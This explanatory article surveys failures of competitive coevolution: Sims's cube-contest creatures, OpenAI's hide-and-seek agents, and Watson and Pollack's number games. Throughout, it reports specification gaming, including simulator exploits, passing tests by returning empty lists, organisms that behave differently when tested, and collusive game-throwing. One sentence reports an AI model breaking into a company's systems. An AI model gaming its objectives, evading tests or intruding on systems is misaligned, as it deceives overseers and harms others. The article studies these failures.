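# Failures of competitive coevolution, and whether opponents make specification gaming worse

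## What is competitive coevolution, and what counts as gaming in it?

Competitive coevolution is an automated search method in which a program breeds candidate solutions to a problem and scores each one in contests against opponents that are also evolving. It belongs to evolutionary computation, the field that uses natural selection to design things or to study evolution itself. Interest in it dates from the early 1990s, when Daniel Hillis used it to design sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order. Researchers have since applied it to board games, poker, pursuit robots and simulated creatures. By 2026 it had also become a research theme for AI agents. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) surveys that work and groups it by whether agents, their environments or the evolution mechanisms themselves coevolve. The method has had some striking successes,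 but it also has well-documented failures, most of which occur because a candidate's score depends on which opponents it faces.

### How an evolutionary algorithm works

Evolution needs copying, variation and selection, and a computer can supply all three. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how a program does this. It copies a data structure that represents a candidate, changes parts of it at random, and breeds from the candidates that score best. The fitness function computes that score from a candidate's behaviour. For a walking robot, the score might be the distance it covers before falling.

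Cartlidge's doctoral thesis on coevolution, *Rules of Engagement* (2004), includes a toy case in which a program has to find the 19-character phrase "Rules of Engagement", starting from 100 random strings of letters and spaces.

1. It scores each string by the number of characters that match the phrase.
2. It picks pairs of parents at random, with better odds for higher scores.
3. It joins the front of one parent to the back of the other, then gives each character of the offspring a 2% chance of changing.
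4. When it has 100 offspring, they replace the parents, and the scoring starts again.

In one of Cartlidge's illustrations, two parents with 17 correct characters each happen to combine into the whole phrase, and a mutation then spoils one letter. Variation is blind, and the progress comes from selection. In the run the thesis reports, the best score rose from 4 to 19 in 44 generations. By then the program had examined 4,500 of roughly 6 × 10³² possible strings.

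The fitness function here is fixed, so a string's score doesn't depend on the rest of the population. A string with 15 matches scores 15 in both the first generation and the fortieth. Its chance of leaving offspring does depend on the other strings, because 15 is an excellent score early in the run and a poor one later.

### Top speed or races won

*Learning lessons from the common cold* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2002) uses the task of evolving a fast car to distinguish two ways of scoring. A designer can measure each car's top speed, which is a fixed fitness function, or race a sample of the cars against each other and reward each in proportion to the races it wins. The second method is competitive coevolution if the rivals are also evolving.

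A score won in this way is a candidate's relative fitness. *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (2026), which studies populations of language-model agents whose prompts evolve while the models' weights stay fixed, writes it as an average:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{j \in O_i} m(a_i, a_j)$$

Here *O<sub>i</sub>* is the set of current opponents that agent *i* meets, and *m* is agent *i*'s expected score against agent *j*, between 0 and 1.

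Relative fitness can stay the same while the competitors get better or worse. If three cars with top speeds of 150, 160 and 170 km/h each race the other two, and the faster car always wins, their relative fitnesses are 0, ½ and 1. Three cars that were each 100 km/h faster would get the same scores, and so would three that were each 100 km/h slower. The 170 km/h car, which won every race in its own generation, would lose every race against the faster cars, even though the car itself had not changed.

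Absolute quality is performance on the measure the designer actually cares about. It is often unknown while the search runs, and it is not the same as a fixed fitness function. For example, if a designer wants a car that gets round a circuit quickly, selecting for top speed may produce cars that cannot corner, and races won could be a better guide. Both scores are proxies for absolute quality, but only top speed can be compared across generations.

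With a fixed fitness function, a rising graph of average fitness is decent evidence that the candidates are getting better, at least at what the function measures. Cartlidge argues that the same graph is close to worthless for coevolution, because a rising curve may mean that one population has improved, that the other has got worse, or that both have declined at different rates. Researchers therefore look for a measure outside the contest, such as a test of every possible input or a fixed benchmark opponent. *Inheritance as an Admission Test* likewise includes a separate "reference performance" for each agent in its model of the process, because relative fitness "cannot by itself certify progress".

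### Who plays whom

Members of a single population can compete with each other, as when evolving chess programs play one another. Designers may also set up two populations with opposed goals, such as pursuers and evaders, and care about both. In many applications, though, only one side matters. That side holds the candidate solutions, and the other holds the tests. Hillis, for example, evolved sorting networks alongside lists of numbers, and a list did well when the networks failed to sort it.

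Following Hillis, researchers call the candidates hosts and the tests parasites. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021), in *Substitution of the Fittest*, also call them learners and teachers, and note that the labels lose much of their meaning when both sides share an encoding and play the same game. Whether a run pits hosts against parasites affects how it should be judged. A host–parasite run that yields unbeatable tests and poor candidates has failed, however well the tests scored, whereas a pursuit experiment that yields superb evaders and hopeless pursuers has still produced something of interest.

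Under Cartlidge's definition, a search is coevolutionary only if a candidate's expected score depends on other individuals that are evolving in response to it. A search that scores candidates in contests against fixed or random opponents is ordinary evolution with an unusual fitness function.

### Why designers chose contests

People usually score candidates by competition because they can't write down a better measure. *Coevolutionary Principles*, a handbook chapter, describes coevolutionary algorithms as methods for problems in which no function for evaluating candidates is present or known. To take Cartlidge's example, it is hard to define what makes a good tennis player but easy to count the matches a player wins.

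A fixed panel of opponents would also give a count, but Cartlidge sees two problems with it. The panel may be so weak or so strong that everyone gets the same result, or its members may share a quirk. If they are all right-handed tennis players, for example, the search will favour players who are good at beating right-handers, and their win rates will overstate how well they play tennis. Cartlidge considers picking a panel without either problem equivalent to defining an absolute fitness function, which the designer was trying to avoid. Evolving the opponents should, in principle, remove shared quirks, because individuals with an exploitable habit lose and leave few descendants, but it doesn't guarantee opponents of the right strength.

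The hope is that coevolution will produce opponents of the right strength by itself. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019), a study of evolving robots, describes a self-regulating process in which the problem gets harder as the agents get better, because their competitors are improving too. Agents therefore face opponents of similar skill. Coevolution can also help a search that is stuck. Under a fixed function, a population can settle on a mediocre design that no small change improves, whereas opponents that evolve to beat that design remove its advantage, and the search moves on. Both benefits depend on a sustained arms race, and Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge report that one rarely materialises.

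### Gaming and Goodhart's law

Specification gaming means scoring well by the stated rule without achieving what the designer wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard example, a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm raised that face by turning the block upside down instead of stacking it.

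The definition applies only when a designer has a purpose. Cartlidge makes the related point about coevolution in general that natural selection has no objective standard of success, so nobody can call its results disappointing. The same holds for a researcher who runs a simulation merely to see what happens, but an engineer who wants a sorting network can be disappointed. Even when there is a purpose, it can be unclear whether a solution counts as gaming. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped block on a spectrum with Move 37, which astonished experts and helped the Go program AlphaGo win a game against Lee Sedol. Both met the stated objective in unexpected ways, and Krakovna and colleagues know of no objective test for telling unwelcome solutions from welcome ones.

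They also count the training environment, along with the reward, as part of the specification. In coevolution, the opponents are part of the environment, so part of the specification evolves, and no designer wrote that part. The written rule ("win races") stays constant, but what it takes to satisfy the rule changes from one generation to the next.

Goodhart's law is the general principle behind such cases. Its popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*). *Embedded Agency* (2019) attributes the effect to optimisation, which amplifies slight differences between what people ask for and what they want. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further doesn't help the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms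 that goal. In coevolution, the win rate would rise with no gain in absolute quality under the weak form, and while quality falls under the strong form. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) names four variants. In one of them, adversarial Goodhart, a measure fails because another agent with its own goal acts on the measure or on those who optimise it.

### Four things a competitor can exploit

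The simulated world is the most familiar target of gaming. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved control software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. According to Lehman and colleagues, the programs applied a force too large for the computer to store, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. The simulator then calculated no stress on the aircraft or pilot, which earned a perfect score. A racing car that gained speed from a fault in the simulated friction would also be exploiting an error in the simulator.

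A competitor can also exploit the scoring rule even when the simulated world works correctly. Lehman and colleagues describe a program-repair system that had to fix a faulty sorting routine. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, so the repaired routine passed by returning an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. The equivalent in a race would be a car that wins by cutting across the infield because the rule requires only that it cross the finish line.

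In a contest, an evolving player can also exploit its opponent's weaknesses. Cartlidge imagines tennis players who evolve against slow-reacting rivals, and so hit the ball harder and harder but neglect accuracy, agility and stamina. In a real case, from a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, students entered programs that played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by opening with a move an enormous distance away. The other programs enlarged their stored board to include the move, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

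Finally, candidates can exploit the selection process around the score, which determines who meets whom, when testing happens, and which candidates survive. The biologist and computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of digital organisms from replicating any faster, so his system tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates levelled off, then began to climb again. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when those inputs appeared. Randomising the inputs helped only partly, because some organisms then performed the rate-raising tasks only some of the time, which gave them a fair chance of passing the test and replicating faster afterwards. In coevolution, players can exploit the process jointly. Cartlidge's hypothetical chess players alternate colours and deliberately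 lose every game they play as black, so each gets half the points without playing well.

Only some of these cases are gaming in the strict sense. The aircraft brakes, the empty list and Ofria's organisms are, because in each case a high score or a passed test indicated something that had not happened. Exploiting an opponent's weakness is different, because it may be exactly what the designer asked for, just as hitting harder against a slow rival is a normal part of tennis. The search has succeeded if the designer wanted a player that could beat that particular opponent. A designer who wanted a good all-round player would be disappointed, but the cause would be too narrow a sample of opponents rather than a loophole in the rules. The tic-tac-toe entry is harder to classify. Its opening move was legal on an unlimited board and won the games, but a teacher who wanted to compare skill at the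 game learned nothing about it from those wins.

Several failures of coevolution have names of their own, and most of them can occur without any loophole:

- Cycling: populations abandon and rediscover the same strategies while each step looks like an improvement. It is likelier where the game is intransitive, so that A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A.
- Forgetting: an ability to beat some earlier opponent evolves away, as *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020) defines it.
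- Disengagement: one side wins or loses every contest, so scores no longer tell its members apart and selection stops guiding either side.
- Overspecialisation: candidates adapt to the quirks of current opponents and do worse against others.
- Mediocre stable state: both sides settle into acceptable scores against each other while neither is good at the task.
- Mode collapse: in generative adversarial networks, where one neural network produces imitations and another tries to detect them, the producer makes only a few of the kinds of example present in its training data.

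The central question is whether selection against an adversary produces more or less gaming than a fixed fitness function. Either is plausible. A search can exploit the flaws in a fixed function for as long as it runs, whereas an evolving opponent with a flaw tends to lose and disappear. But an opponent is also one more thing to exploit, and competition discourages gaming only when the gaming puts a player at a disadvantage. It doesn't discourage players from exploiting a physics bug that helps both sides, or from throwing a game when that benefits them both.

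## What did evolved creatures exploit when they competed?

In 1994 Karl Sims, a researcher at the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, bred simulated creatures that competed for possession of a cube. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), a four-minute video, shows these contests alongside creatures that evolved alone for tasks such as swimming and jumping. Comparing the two groups helps separate tricks that appeared with or without a rival from those that made sense only against one.

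### How the contest worked

A creature consisted of rigid blocks connected by joints, with a network of simple processing units that read its sensors and applied forces at the joints. A single genetic description specified both the body and the network, so they evolved together, and a duplicated limb came with its own copy of the circuitry that moved it. The sensors measured joint angles and physical contact. They also detected the direction of two lights, one in the cube and one at the opponent's centre of mass, which let a creature track both.

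Sims typically used populations of 300 and let one fifth survive each generation. The survivors' offspring filled the remaining places, with higher scorers producing more offspring. Most runs had two species, which bred separately and fought each other. Sims tried several ways of pairing creatures and preferred to match them all against the previous generation's highest scorer. In a single population of 300, this takes 299 contests per generation, compared with 44,850 if every creature meets every other. It also prevents a creature from scoring well just because it drew a weak opponent. However, selection then depends on how one creature behaves, which can change abruptly when a different creature scores best.

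The two contestants started on the ground on opposite sides of the cube and had 8 simulated seconds. The program then measured the distance from the cube's centre to the nearest point on each creature's body. If those distances are *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub>, the first creature's score is

$$f_1 = 1 + \frac{d_2 - d_1}{d_1 + d_2}$$

Each creature's score ranged from 0 to 2, and the two scores always added up to 2. When both creatures touched the cube, an adjustment to the distances favoured the one that surrounded it more.

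Suppose a creature finishes at distance 1 from the cube and its opponent at distance 3. The creature scores 1.5. If it shoves the opponent out to distance 9, it scores 1.8 without getting any closer to the cube. To score 1.8 by approaching the cube instead, with the opponent still at distance 3, it would have to finish at distance one third.

For small movements, the formula gives the creature that is losing the race more for pushing its opponent back than for moving the same amount closer. A push is worth *d*<sub>1</sub>/*d*<sub>2</sub> times as much as an approach of the same size. If a creature is at distance 1 and its opponent is at distance 3, the creature gains only a third as much from a push as from an approach, while its opponent gains three times as much.

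Sims deliberately rewarded creatures for keeping the opponent away from the cube as well as for reaching it, and he scored them by margin of victory so that they would evolve to win by as much as possible.

### Tricks that worked without an opponent

The best-known exploit in Sims's work is falling over. According to Lehman and colleagues, when Sims first tried to evolve creatures that moved across land, he used average ground speed over ten simulated seconds as the fitness function. The creatures became tall and rigid, and toppled. Some added a somersault to carry the motion further. This converted their initial height into speed, so they scored well without walking.

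A tall creature could do the same in the contest by collapsing onto the cube, so Sims took two measures against this. Before the contest, the simulator let each creature go limp under gravity until it settled, so that it could not start in a precarious pose. The program then placed the creature behind an imaginary plane that sloped up and away from the cube, which forced taller creatures to start further back. These measures discouraged falling, but some creatures still reached the cube by stretching out as they fell forward.

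Competition did not stop creatures from falling onto the cube. A creature that fell quickly was hard to beat, and the natural response for its rivals was to get there faster, perhaps by falling as well. A designer who disliked the result had to change the starting conditions to stop it.

Creatures also exploited errors in the simulated physics without having a rival. Lehman and colleagues describe swimmers that twitched small body parts very fast. The simulator calculated motion in steps, and rapid movement made its errors accumulate, which gave the creatures free propulsion. Jumping creatures used a fault in how the simulator handled collisions to launch themselves into the air by knocking the corners of two of their own body parts together. Sims kept a reel of "bloopers" that shows some of these unexpected exploits.

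The simulator for the cube contest calculated motion more accurately than the swimmers' simulator and could shorten its time steps when necessary. The contest therefore can't show whether competing creatures would have found the swimmers' bug sooner or later than solitary ones did. Sims expected both competing and solitary creatures to find any error that leaked energy, even one caused by rounding.

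A later case, which involved no opponents, suggests how persistently evolved creatures exploit a fixed scoring function. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that stood still. Krcah then scored them by the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, and the winners became long poles with a heavy top. They kicked the foot off the ground and tipped over head first, which swung the foot into the air and raised the best scores nearly tenfold without a jump.

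### Tricks that needed an opponent

If neither the opponent nor the cube ever moved, *d*<sub>2</sub> would be constant and a creature could improve its score only by getting closer to the cube. So, as a rough test, a behaviour that Sims described depends on having a rival if it raises the creature's score by increasing *d*<sub>2</sub> or by preventing the opponent from reducing it.

Several creatures evolved ways to keep their opponents from the cube. One large creature nudged the cube aside and then pinned down its smaller opponent. Others pushed the opponent away, or jabbed at it before curling around the cube. A two-armed creature covered the cube with its body, which brought it close to the cube and blocked the opponent from reaching it. Several more knocked the cube sideways with one arm and caught it with the other. A creature scored only on its own distance from the cube would have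 had no reason to move it.

Of the four targets of exploitation (the simulated world, the scoring rule, the opponent and the selection process), these creatures exploited the opponent. Sims had deliberately rewarded this, so it is hard to call it specification gaming. But an engineer who wanted machines that fetch cubes, and had added the opponent only to make the search harder, would have got machines that wrestle opponents instead.

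One crab-like creature could walk, which few managed, but it kept walking blindly past the cube and over its opponent. This was simply poor control, and it lowered the creature's score because only the final distances counted.

The crab was an extreme case, but Sims observed that most creatures behaved in much the same way whatever their opponent did, even though they had sensors that could locate it. An exception was an arm-like creature that used its light sensors to follow the cube. Most adaptation to opponents therefore happened in the population over generations, rather than during a contest. Sims suggested that breeding many species instead of one or two might change this, because an individual would then have to beat a greater variety of strategies.

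Fixed habits were easy to exploit. Some counter-strategies relied on one specific weakness, and the other species could defeat them with a small change within a few generations. Others defeated the original strategy for good, and the losing species had to evolve something new to regain the lead. The lead changed hands many times in some runs. In one of the four runs that Sims plotted, one species found a good strategy early and the other never evolved an effective answer in 100 generations. This resembles disengagement, but the score still distinguished narrow defeats from heavy ones, so selection could still favor creatures that lost by less.

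### How good were the winners?

Sims hoped that competition would produce more complex and interesting creatures than optimisation alone, but didn't run a controlled comparison. The solitary creatures had different tasks, so their results can't provide that comparison. Sims also chose to use a single shared opponent based on a subjective view of which runs looked most interesting, because the contest had no simple overall measure of success.

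The closest thing to an outside test was a tournament among the best creatures from many runs. A two-armed creature that swept the cube aside very quickly won, narrowly ahead of the arm that followed the light. Another finalist could pick up the cube and walk away with it. It beat some opponents by huge margins, but it was slow to reach the cube and tended to lose to faster creatures, so its margins depended more on which opponents it faced than on how good it was.

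Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, repeated the contest and took measurements. They evolved two populations for 500 generations, and each creature faced the other side's current champion. A creature's score was the simple difference between the two distances, so a shove counted as much as an approach of the same length. Afterwards they took 50 champions from each population, about one every ten generations, and matched each against all 50 from the other side. The grid of results shows whether a champion could beat opponents from earlier and later generations as well as its own.

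In one run, the second population had a champion around generation 110 that could beat all 50 opposing champions, including those that had not yet evolved. A new creature replaced it by finishing closer to the cube, relative to the current opponent. The first population then took the lead by evolving creatures that could beat the newcomer, although the discarded champion would have beaten those creatures. Miconi and Channon attribute this to overspecialisation. No creature had cheated, and the score correctly measured a bigger win, but only over one opponent.

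They found a second way to lose ability, which they call confusion. When one population produced a new type of champion, it could change the ranking in the other. The creature that did least badly against that champion became its own population's champion, even if it still lost and did poorly against almost every other opponent.

Miconi and Channon then also tested champions against those from another run, to see how far their success carried over. One population did rather badly in this wider test, even though some of its champions had beaten every opponent in their own run. A population from the other run did much better, although none of its champions had a perfect record in its own run. Even champions with perfect records differed greatly in the wider test. A perfect record can come from weak opposition, and this can't be detected from results within the run.

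### Crashing the other player

The five-in-a-row program whose strange move made its opponents run out of memory exploited them more literally. According to Lehman and colleagues, the student who entered it used a method for evolving neural networks that had earlier produced Othello players. The network gave its chosen square as a pair of coordinates, and its output units used an exponential function, so a modest increase in the input multiplied the output many times over. This was a clever way to cover a wide range of positions, but it also let evolution easily produce moves to absurdly distant squares.

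The program exploited a weakness in how its opponents stored the board, which was unrelated to how well they played. The trick also depended on the tournament counting a crash as a forfeit. Unlike falling over, it required an opponent, because there had to be another program to crash.

This case is weaker evidence about coevolution than it may appear. Other students wrote the opposing programs, most of which used conventional search. Lehman and colleagues don't describe these programs as evolving in response, and if they didn't, this was ordinary evolution against a set of opponents. Evolving opponents might have lost the flaw, since programs that crash leave no descendants, but only if mutation could alter the code that stored the board. If a programmer had written that code by hand and evolution changed only the choice of moves, every opponent would have kept the flaw however long the contest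 went on.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), from a team at OpenAI, describes a similar but much larger experiment in which agents learned hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a neural network so that actions that led to reward become more likely. Bowen Baker, who led the project, told Quanta Magazine for *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* that "we aren't doing evolution in this environment", though Baker did see analogous patterns. As in coevolution, each side's reward depended on an opponent that was also changing.

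According to OpenAI, hiders received +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and seekers received the opposite. Neither side earned anything for touching an object. Seekers could not move during an initial preparation period, which gave hiders time to arrange the arena.

The behaviour went through six phases. At first, hiders ran and seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, hiders were building shelters from boxes and walls. Tens of millions of games later, seekers were pushing ramps up to the shelters and climbing in. Hiders then moved the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them in place. The researchers suspected that no new strategies would appear, but after almost 390 million games, seekers began to climb a locked ramp, step onto a nearby box and ride it across the arena to look over the walls. After 458 million games, hiders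 stopped this "box surfing" by locking the boxes beforehand.

Besides the six phases, the team listed several unintended behaviours, and Packt Hub reproduces the list. The last column classifies each behaviour by its target.

| Behaviour | How it worked | What it exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Box surfing (seekers) | Agents moved by applying force to themselves, so a seeker could grab the box it stood on and carry it along | The simulated world |
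| Ramp removal (hiders) | Hiders abused the physics of contact to get ramps out of the play area | The simulated world |
| Ramp launching (seekers) | Seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and shot upwards | The simulated world |
| Endless running (hiders) | In rare cases, hiders took a box and kept running with it | The scoring rule, which at first did not penalise leaving the play area |

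Inverse also reports that the hiders got rid of the ramps by pushing them through the outside walls at certain angles. A real wall would have stopped the ramps, so this was an error in the simulator, much like the one that launched Sims's jumping creatures. But a solitary agent would have had little reason to use it, since removing a ramp helps only if someone else is going to climb it. This makes it harder than it was with Sims's creatures to separate exploits that need a rival from those that don't. Box surfing is hard to classify for a different reason. The seekers used it to find hiders, but an agent with no opponents might have learned the same trick if it had earned rewards for seeing over walls.

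Opponents eliminated only some of these exploits. Hiders ended box surfing without any change to the simulator, because the game already let them lock boxes, but it took them nearly 70 million games. Seekers could not counter a missing ramp, since no action in the game would bring one back. To discourage endless running, the designers added a penalty for going too far outside the play area.

The hide-and-seek agents could do no harm outside their arena, but shortcuts of this kind have since become a practical danger. In July 2026, after an OpenAI model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, the head of an independent testing company told Axios, in *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), that the consequences were getting more severe as models grew more powerful.

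OpenAI compared competition with an alternative, but it measured skills and did not count exploits. It trained other agents without opponents and rewarded them for reaching situations they had rarely encountered. Those agents moved objects around, seemingly without direction, whereas the hide-and-seek agents built shelters. Reward is a poor guide to progress when both sides are learning, so OpenAI also gave the agents separate tests. Agents trained on hide-and-seek did better than agents starting from scratch on many of the tests, but not drastically better. They could position boxes precisely enough to build a shelter, but a little further training was not enough for them to use that skill for anything else.

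## Why can selection against opponents fail even in a game of comparing numbers?

When a contest between simulated creatures goes wrong, it is hard to say why, because bodies, physics and the scoring rule all play a part and there is usually no independent measure of how good a creature is. In *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (2001), Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack removed nearly all of these complications by defining three "number games", in which a player is just a number or a short list of numbers, and the designer wants the numbers to be high. An experimenter can therefore see absolute quality throughout the run and compare it with the relative fitness that drives selection. Even these games can go wrong in several of the ways that elaborate experiments do.

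### How the games work

Each player is a string of bits whose value is the number of ones, so a 100-bit string can have any value from 0 to 100. In games with several dimensions, each segment of the string gives a separate number, so ten segments of ten bits give ten numbers from 0 to 10.

This encoding biases mutation towards the middle of the range. A string with more ones than zeros is more likely to lose a one than to gain one. If a mutation flips one randomly chosen bit in a 100-bit string of value *v*, the average change in value is

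$$\frac{100 - v}{100} - \frac{v}{100} = 1 - \frac{v}{50}$$

The average change is −0.6 at a value of 80, zero at 50 and +0.6 at 20. Without selection, a population drifts towards 50, so it takes continued selection to hold it higher. This makes failures easy to spot, because a population above 50 slides back when selection stops favouring higher values.

Players earn their scores against a random sample of the other population. Richter (2014), in *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates*, defines the score as the share of those opponents that the player beats, so 9 wins in 15 contests give 0.6. The games differ in how they decide a contest:

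| Game | A player is | The winner has the higher number |
|---|---|---|
| Single number | One number from 0 to 100 | Overall |
| Greatest difference | Several numbers | On the dimension where the two players differ most |
| Least difference | Several numbers | On the dimension where the two players differ least |

In the first game, absolute quality is the number itself, and in the other two it is the total. Noble's university lecture on the games, *Co-evolutionary Design II*, describes a successful run of the first game. Two populations of 25 compete, each player meets 15 opponents, and both populations reach the maximum.

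### How a lead erases differences in score

The single-number game has no trade-offs and no cycles, since 60 beats 50, 50 beats 40, and 60 also beats 40. Selection can still fail, though. Noble reports that when each player meets one opponent instead of 15, the populations periodically disengage and stop providing each other with a selection gradient.

A player's expected score is the share of the opposing population below it. If opponents were spread evenly from 0 to 100, a player at 70 would score about 0.7 and a player at 80 about 0.8, so relative fitness would track absolute quality. Richter says the two measures converge when the spread is even and the sample is large. But evolving populations tend to bunch together. Against opponents that all lie between 40 and 45, players at 46, 60 and 75 each score 1. A player at 60 would still score 1 if it rose to 61 or fell to 50. Selection can't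 distinguish between the opponents either, because they score 0 against these players whether they are at 40 or 45.

Mutation bias then drives the change in scores. If the leaders are at 70 and the trailing population is at 50, each flipped bit lowers the leaders' scores by 0.4 on average, while the others stay level. The leaders' scores fall until the populations overlap and contests distinguish between players again. Both populations can then improve until one pulls ahead by chance and the cycle repeats, even though the better player always wins.

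Small samples also make selection less accurate. Suppose opponents are spread evenly over the ten values from 46 to 55. A player at 51 beats five of the values and a player at 50 beats four. If each meets one opponent, drawn independently, the better player gets the higher score 30% of the time, the worse player does so 20% of the time, and otherwise they tie. With 15 opponents each, the figures are 65% and 23%. Larger samples therefore help while the populations overlap. Once every contest has the same result, no sample size helps, and any remedy has to change the opponents or the way they earn their scores.

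As with the racing cars, a player's score changes when its opponents do, even if the player stays the same. *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* (2015) describes this as coevolution deforming the fitness landscape, the surface of scores that selection climbs.

### How one ability decays while another improves

Overspecialisation appears under the greatest-difference rule, which compares players only on the dimension where they differ most. In two dimensions, a player at (9,7) beats an opponent at (3,7) because it leads by 6 on the first dimension. If its second number falls to 5, the players still differ most on the first dimension, so it still wins. Its total has dropped from 16 to 14, but its score is unchanged.

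The second number could fall as far as 2 before this opponent stopped losing. Selection therefore does not maintain the second ability, and it decays because mutation tends to lower any number above 5. If the opponents later reach (9,7), the second dimension decides contests again and the player at (9,5) loses. Selection now favours the second ability, and the first may decay once it no longer decides contests. A population can alternate this way, recovering one ability while losing the other.

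Noble reports that in the ten-dimensional version, players specialised on a few dimensions at a time and no true generalists evolved. The rule can strongly favour specialists. For example, a player with 10 on one dimension and 1 on the other nine, a total of 19, beats an opponent with 5 on every dimension, a total of 50. The specialist wins because the players differ by 5 on its best dimension and by only 4 on each of the others.

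With two dimensions, the greatest-difference rule cannot produce cycles. A player that leads by more on one dimension than it trails on the other must have the larger total, so the rule is equivalent to comparing totals. The decay from (9,7) to (9,5) is therefore overspecialisation without cyclic superiority. The rule can produce cycles once there are three or more dimensions. For instance, (6,6,3) beats (4,7,4), which beats (5,5,5), which beats (6,6,3). Ten-dimensional runs may therefore mix overspecialisation and cyclic superiority.

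Watson and Pollack's main lesson is that coevolution can fail without cyclic superiority. Populations can oscillate because abilities have several dimensions, or because perceived performance differs from performance on an outside measure. Oscillation therefore does not prove that the game contains a cycle.

As in Miconi and Channon's cube contests, overspecialisation here involves no cheating, because each win is correct under the rule.

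### How a population can win at every step and return to its start

The least-difference rule makes superiority intransitive even with two dimensions. Take the players (1,6), (4,5) and (2,4), and suppose that everyone in a population is at (4,5) when a mutant at (1,6) appears. The mutant beats all of them, leaves more offspring and takes over. Two more takeovers bring the population back to where it started:

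| Current population | Challenger | Differences | Deciding comparison | Total before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4,5) | (1,6) | 3 and 1 | Second number: 6 beats 5 | 9 → 7 |
| (1,6) | (2,4) | 1 and 2 | First number: 2 beats 1 | 7 → 6 |
| (2,4) | (4,5) | 2 and 1 | Second number: 5 beats 4 | 6 → 9 |

Every challenger beat every player it replaced, so a record of contests between successive generations would show only improvement. But two of the three takeovers lowered absolute quality, and the third only restored it. Watson and Pollack say that a population in this situation "chases its own tail".

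Under this rule, a large advantage on one dimension is also useless if the players are closer on another. In a game with ten dimensions, a player with 9 on nine dimensions and 0 on the tenth has a total of 81, yet it loses to a player with 1 on every dimension and a total of 10. The two are closest on the tenth dimension, where 1 beats 0. Noble reports that selection under this rule can lower absolute quality, and that genetic drift does not explain the decline.

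However, a population won't necessarily follow a cycle in the rules. A mutant at (5,6) would also beat everyone at (4,5), and it is better on both numbers. The outcome depends on which winning mutants appear and how often.

### Telling focusing from intransitivity

Populations that neglect an ability can produce graphs similar to those of populations that follow a cycle. The neglect comes from a focusing problem, in which selection concentrates on some abilities at the expense of others. The cycle comes from an intransitive game, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. In *Focusing versus Intransitivity*, Bucci and Pollack examined the geometry of both and proved that a large class of coevolution problems can be represented as comparisons of numbers along several ordered dimensions. Lessons from the number games therefore apply more widely than the games' simplicity suggests.

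In Bucci's "focusing game", a challenger wins if it exceeds the current player on either of two numbers. The player (1,6) wins when it challenges (4,5), because 6 is greater than 5. But (4,5) also wins when it challenges (1,6), because 4 is greater than 1. A population could switch between them indefinitely and record a win each time, although neither player is better on both numbers.

One way to expose this is to keep the results of different tests separate instead of adding them up. Jaśkowski and Krawiec, in *Coordinate System Archive for Coevolution*, name adding up results as one reason coevolution suffers from overspecialisation, lost gradients and cycling. Two chess programs that each pass five tests out of ten get the same score, even if one passes only endgame tests and the other only opening tests. Under Pareto dominance, a stricter comparison, one program is better only if it passes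 every test the other passes and at least one more. For a fixed set of tests, this comparison can never rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

The underlying dimensions of a real game are usually unknown, but there may be few of them. Jaśkowski and Krawiec give the example of Nim, a game in which players take sticks from piles, played with one stick in one pile and three in the other. This version has 144 strategies. Merging those that always get the same results leaves six for the first player and nine for the second. Two dimensions are enough to preserve every dominance relation among the first player's six.

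The drawback of the stricter comparison is that it leaves many pairs unranked. Funes and Pujals, in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, warn that in an intransitive problem there may be undominated players everywhere. Selection then only weakly favors any one direction, and the population could scatter.

### Does a cycle in the rules prevent progress?

Funes and Pujals analysed about the simplest coevolutionary algorithm possible. It keeps one player, a pair of numbers with no upper or lower limit. At each step it makes a random mutant within a distance of 1 from the player, and the mutant replaces the player if it wins. They proved that the long-run outcome depends on the average of all the winning mutations.

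Under the least-difference rule, half of the winning mutants are better on both numbers. The other half gain on one number and lose more on the other, as (1,6) did when it replaced (4,5). On average, each accepted mutation still raises each number by about 0.12, compared with about 0.30 if contests compared totals. Intransitivity therefore slows this algorithm to about two fifths of the speed but doesn't stop it.

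Over *n* accepted mutations, the average total gain grows in proportion to *n*, while random wandering grows only with the square root of *n*. The gain eventually outweighs the wandering, so late players almost always beat early ones.

Other rules have worse results. If the winning mutations balance perfectly in all directions, the average step is zero and the player wanders at random. Funes and Pujals consider such a balance infinitely unlikely among all possible games. They also describe a "deceiving" game, in which the average step points towards players that lose to the one it started from. The algorithm then moves steadily in one direction, and the player wins every contest along the way, but its chance of losing to its ancestors approaches certainty.

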